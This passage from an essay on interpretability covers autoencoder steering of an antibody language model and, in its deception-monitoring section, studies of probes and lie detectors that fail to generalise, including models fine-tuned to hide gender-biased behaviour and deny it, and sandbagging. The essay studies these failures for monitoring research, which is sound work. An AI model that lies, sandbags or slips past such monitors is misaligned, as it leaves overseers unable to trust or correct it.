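Steering needs that evidence from the start, as a study of antibody models illustrates. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with p-IgGen, a small language model that generates antibody sequences. They trained two kinds of sparse autoencoder on its activations. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the few largest feature values for each activation vector, 32 in this study. An ordered autoencoder also ranks its features, and its training pushes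 the early ones to capture broad structure. Part of each antibody comes from one of several J genes, of which IGHJ4 is the most widely used.

In the last layer, the best TopK feature for IGHJ4 had an F1 of 0.75 as a predictor of the gene, compared with 0.51 for always answering "IGHJ4". Adding the feature's direction to the activations did not reliably increase the share of IGHJ4 among the sequences the model generated. Features in earlier layers predicted the gene better, with F1 scores of up to 0.95, but Haque and colleagues report, without showing the data, that steering failed across layers and for other genes too.

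With the ordered autoencoder, however, adding more of one feature's direction steadily raised the share of IGHJ4 in 1,000 generated sequences, with a correlation of 0.94 between the strength of the edit and the share. Adding the direction of a feature associated with the absence of IGHJ4 lowered the share, with a correlation of −0.98. The researchers found similar results for another J gene in two other antibody models. The comparison between the autoencoders doesn't isolate the effect of ordering, because the ordered one also had a quarter as many features and was trained on 100,000 sequences instead of 1.8 million.

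The features that worked for steering are hard to name. They are active at scattered positions along the sequence, whereas the TopK features are active in the stretch that the J gene produces. An engineer who wants more IGHJ4 antibodies does not need to name the features. Joshi and colleagues would call such a direction a control handle. It may mix several concepts or act through a route the model does not normally use, so its success does not show that the model represents IGHJ4 in that direction. But if the handle stops working, the engineer can see this in the sequences.

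### Monitoring for deception

People monitor a model's internal state because they cannot tell from its answers whether it is deceiving them, so a false label does more damage in monitoring than in steering. Suppose the feature behind a "deception" alarm really responds to playing a role. When the model lies without playing a role, the alarm stays silent, just as it would if the model were honest. Steering is safer only because people can usually inspect the result. An engineer who suppressed the same feature to make a model honest, and then tested it only on role-play, would also miss the lies it tells outside role-play.

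Something like this seems to happen with real probes. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using role-play scenarios in which the model was either honest or deceptive. They tested it on three other kinds of deception. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a deceptive response above an honest one, was 0.87 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.71 for reports about insider trading, and 0.61 for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly).

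The activations contained the information that the probe missed. Yoo and Skapars trained new probes on each kind of deception, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, and these probes had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95. The original probe had relied on directions specific to the role-play data.

Yoo and Skapars also asked a language model to describe each of the 100 directions from examples and to judge which would generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 highest-rated directions reached 0.88 on the insider-trading reports but only 0.66 on sandbagging. In at least one case, then, the descriptions were useful for building a monitor, and better descriptions led to a better monitor. Yoo and Skapars did not test whether the model uses these directions, and they studied only one model and one set of training data.

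A probe can pass a test of generalisation by relying on a feature that the training and test data happen to share. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that separated lies from honest answers perfectly when researchers trained it on facts about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on another, such as history. There were only 12 facts per subject, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template that all the lies shared. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, attributes the fragility of such probes to narrow training data, and reports an average AUROC of about 0.98 on unseen styles of writing after adding other styles to the training set. This result concerns new styles, which may be easier for a probe than new kinds of deception.

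There may also be no single internal state that corresponds to "deception". In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that their best universal probe raised detection AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so the larger figure is an upper bound. They recommend that organisations decide which type of deception they are worried about and train a probe for it. Such a probe's label would be narrower than "deception" and more likely to be true.

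The most discouraging results come from models that researchers trained to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, fine-tuned 13 models that reason openly about a hidden behaviour, such as treating users differently by gender, and then deny it in their answers. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. They tested three detectors that do not read the models' written reasoning: two probes and a classifier based on output probabilities. When prompts told the original models to lie, these detectors had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, the probes scored 0.52 and 0.65, and the classifier scored 0.50. A detector that reads the written reasoning still scored 0.82, but the researchers had used that reasoning to confirm that the models were lying, which gave this detector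 an advantage.

The better of the two probes still worked well when a prompt, rather than training, produced the gender-based behaviour. So training itself seems to have broken the link between what the probe measures and lying. Developers often retrain their models, and an association that holds in one version may fail in the next.

Researchers also disagree about which responses are lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained language models to classify their own responses as lies or truths, without using probes. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. When a second model with more information reviewed the labels, about a quarter of them changed. Labelling is difficult when, for example, a model plays a company's press officer and gives a false reason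 for a recall. The model may be lying, or it may be representing what its character would say. In the second case, a detector trained on such examples learns to recognise a change of role rather than a lie.

How much this matters depends on what the monitor is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among many, which it can be even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about what a model believes, whether or not the model cooperates.

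Their best detector of its kind on one of the strongest models they tested had a balanced accuracy of 0.84. Suppose it correctly classifies 84% of lies and 84% of honest answers, and one answer in 1,000 is a lie. Among 100,000 answers, it would catch 84 of the 100 lies and raise about 16,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 190 would be correct. The alarms could still help an auditor decide where to look, but a single alarm would be too weak as evidence to accuse the model of lying.

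### What a biologist can learn

The TopK features that failed at steering are more informative for a biologist. Of the three that best predicted IGHJ4 in the last layer, one is most often active at position 117 in a standard antibody numbering, on an amino acid that only IGHJ4 has there. The other two are most often active at positions 119 and 120, where every human J gene has the same amino acid. Haque and colleagues suggest that these two features respond to the sequence just before those positions, which differs between genes.

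A biologist could use the first feature to identify the gene. But turning the feature up does not make the model choose IGHJ4, so a feature can correlate with a biological concept without giving control over it. Haque and colleagues think this may be because the autoencoder splits a broad concept into narrow ones, so several features would have to change together.

Even successful steering would show only what makes the model generate IGHJ4 sequences. An antibody in the body has the IGHJ4 gene because a cell assembled its DNA that way, and editing p-IgGen can't show how cells do this. Kieval's complaint that such methods explain the network instead of the scientist's target applies here, and a claim about antibodies needs evidence from outside the network. Biologists already had that evidence for position 117 because they had published the J gene sequences. The study therefore confirmed that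 the feature tracks something real but added nothing to what people know about the genes.

A new discovery would need new measurements. Suppose a feature is active on antibodies that bind a certain virus, and nobody knows why. The association is enough to suggest which amino acids to study. To show that those amino acids matter for binding, biologists would have to intervene on the antibodies rather than on the model, by making antibodies with and without those amino acids and measuring the difference. If the experiment showed that they matter, it would hardly matter whether the feature affected the model's output.

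### Using a map and making one

A correct reading can also lead people to overestimate what a network can learn. Wu (2026) argues in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that a system may have a representation and use it perfectly without being able to acquire another like it.

Suppose two systems store the same accurate map of six places and the passages between them. Both use the same search procedure, so they give the same correct answer to every question about which places connect and which route is shortest. Both then receive reports of a new set of passages, covering all 15 possible connections between the six places. One system draws a new map from the reports, while the other ignores them and keeps its old map.

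Wu's formal version distinguishes a system's stored map r, its procedure v for answering questions from the map, and its procedure U for changing the map when reports arrive. The answer to a question x about the old map is v(r, x), which does not depend on U. Two systems with the same r and v but different U therefore give the same answer to every such question, so no test limited to questions about the old map can tell them apart.

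Wu's other example requires more inference than the list of all 15 connections, where the failing system may seem to lack only a way to record information. Devices have four features, each present or absent, and one of six rules determines which devices belong to a category. The labels of six well-chosen devices are enough to identify the rule, which then classifies the ten remaining combinations of features. A system could learn any of the six rules from a statement of it and apply it without error, yet be unable to infer it from labelled devices. So acquiring a concept from a description is a different ability from acquiring it from examples.

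If a reading shows that the stored map is accurate and the search procedure is correct, researchers can use it to predict the system's answers to questions nobody has asked yet. They cannot predict from this alone how the system will cope with a new place. The random-walk taxi model has an accurate map of Manhattan, but that does not show that it could learn the streets of Boston from a few rides. Wu makes the same point about Othello-GPT, which uses its representation of the board to predict moves. Training on lists of moves produced that representation, but this is evidence about the training process and does not show that the finished network could work out the rules of another game by watching it.

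Wu defines one of the systems to fail at learning new maps. This doesn't show that real networks cannot learn them, and Wu doesn't claim that it does, but a single possible case is enough to show that one ability does not entail another. The result is logically modest, and Wu calls the proof elementary, but it means that researchers who find a world model in a network still have to test whether the network can learn about new worlds before claiming that it can.

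### Whether a purpose changes what a feature represents

Someone could object that our purpose affects only how much evidence we need, not what a feature represents. A chemist checking whether a white powder is salt will want more tests than a cook will, but what the powder is does not depend on who is asking.

In many cases, an explanation can be adequate for some purpose without describing what is really there. Joshi and colleagues draw this distinction and discuss the language model BERT, whose activations let a linear probe identify parts of speech with over 97% accuracy. Other researchers have found that how accurately a probe can extract a property does not correlate with how much the model's task depends on it. The probe is useful for labelling nouns and verbs, but that does not show whether BERT relies on parts of speech.

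Predicting, steering, monitoring and learning from a model require evidence for different claims, not just different amounts of evidence, and more evidence for one claim may not support another. For example, a thousand successful steering experiments do not show that a feature becomes active when a model deceives someone unprompted. Similarly, showing that a direction controls anything takes more than successful tests of a probe, however many there are.

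The purpose of a reading also affects which rival labels a researcher has to rule out. If the honest statements in a set of examples are all formal and the dishonest ones are all casual, "honest" and "formal" fit a feature equally well. An engineer who wants customer letters to be both honest and formal can ignore the difference, but an auditor cannot. Joshi and colleagues suggest reporting the set of examples along with the feature and its label.

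The required precision also depends on the use. A linear classifier can separate two classes of input equally well after an invertible linear map has mixed all the features together. Steering usually requires the right group of directions, while editing a single fact requires the individual direction. If two autoencoders divide the same plane into different features, either may work for steering, but someone who wants to edit one feature has to know whether the network itself uses that division.

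An inferentialist would say that the objection begs the question, because it assumes that a feature has content apart from the inferences people draw. But even for an inferentialist, whether those inferences are true depends on the network. Once researchers have specified a claim, their purpose doesn't affect whether it is right.

A defender of the accuracy requirement and an engineer who ignores it could both be right about their own case, which resolves part of the dispute. The label on an alarm has to be true of what sets the alarm off, while a steering handle can work without a true label. The strong hope for lie detectors depends on finding out what the model believes, which is no easier for one purpose than for another. Cooney and colleagues point out that testing such a detector is circular, because the test needs a model that believes the opposite of what it says, and showing that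 a model does is already a form of lie detection. They partly got around this by giving their models new tasks that did not ask about the hidden belief but would be affected by it. The models that secretly treated users differently by gender did so on 60% to 78% of these tasks. This is evidence that the information guides what the models do, as the use view requires.
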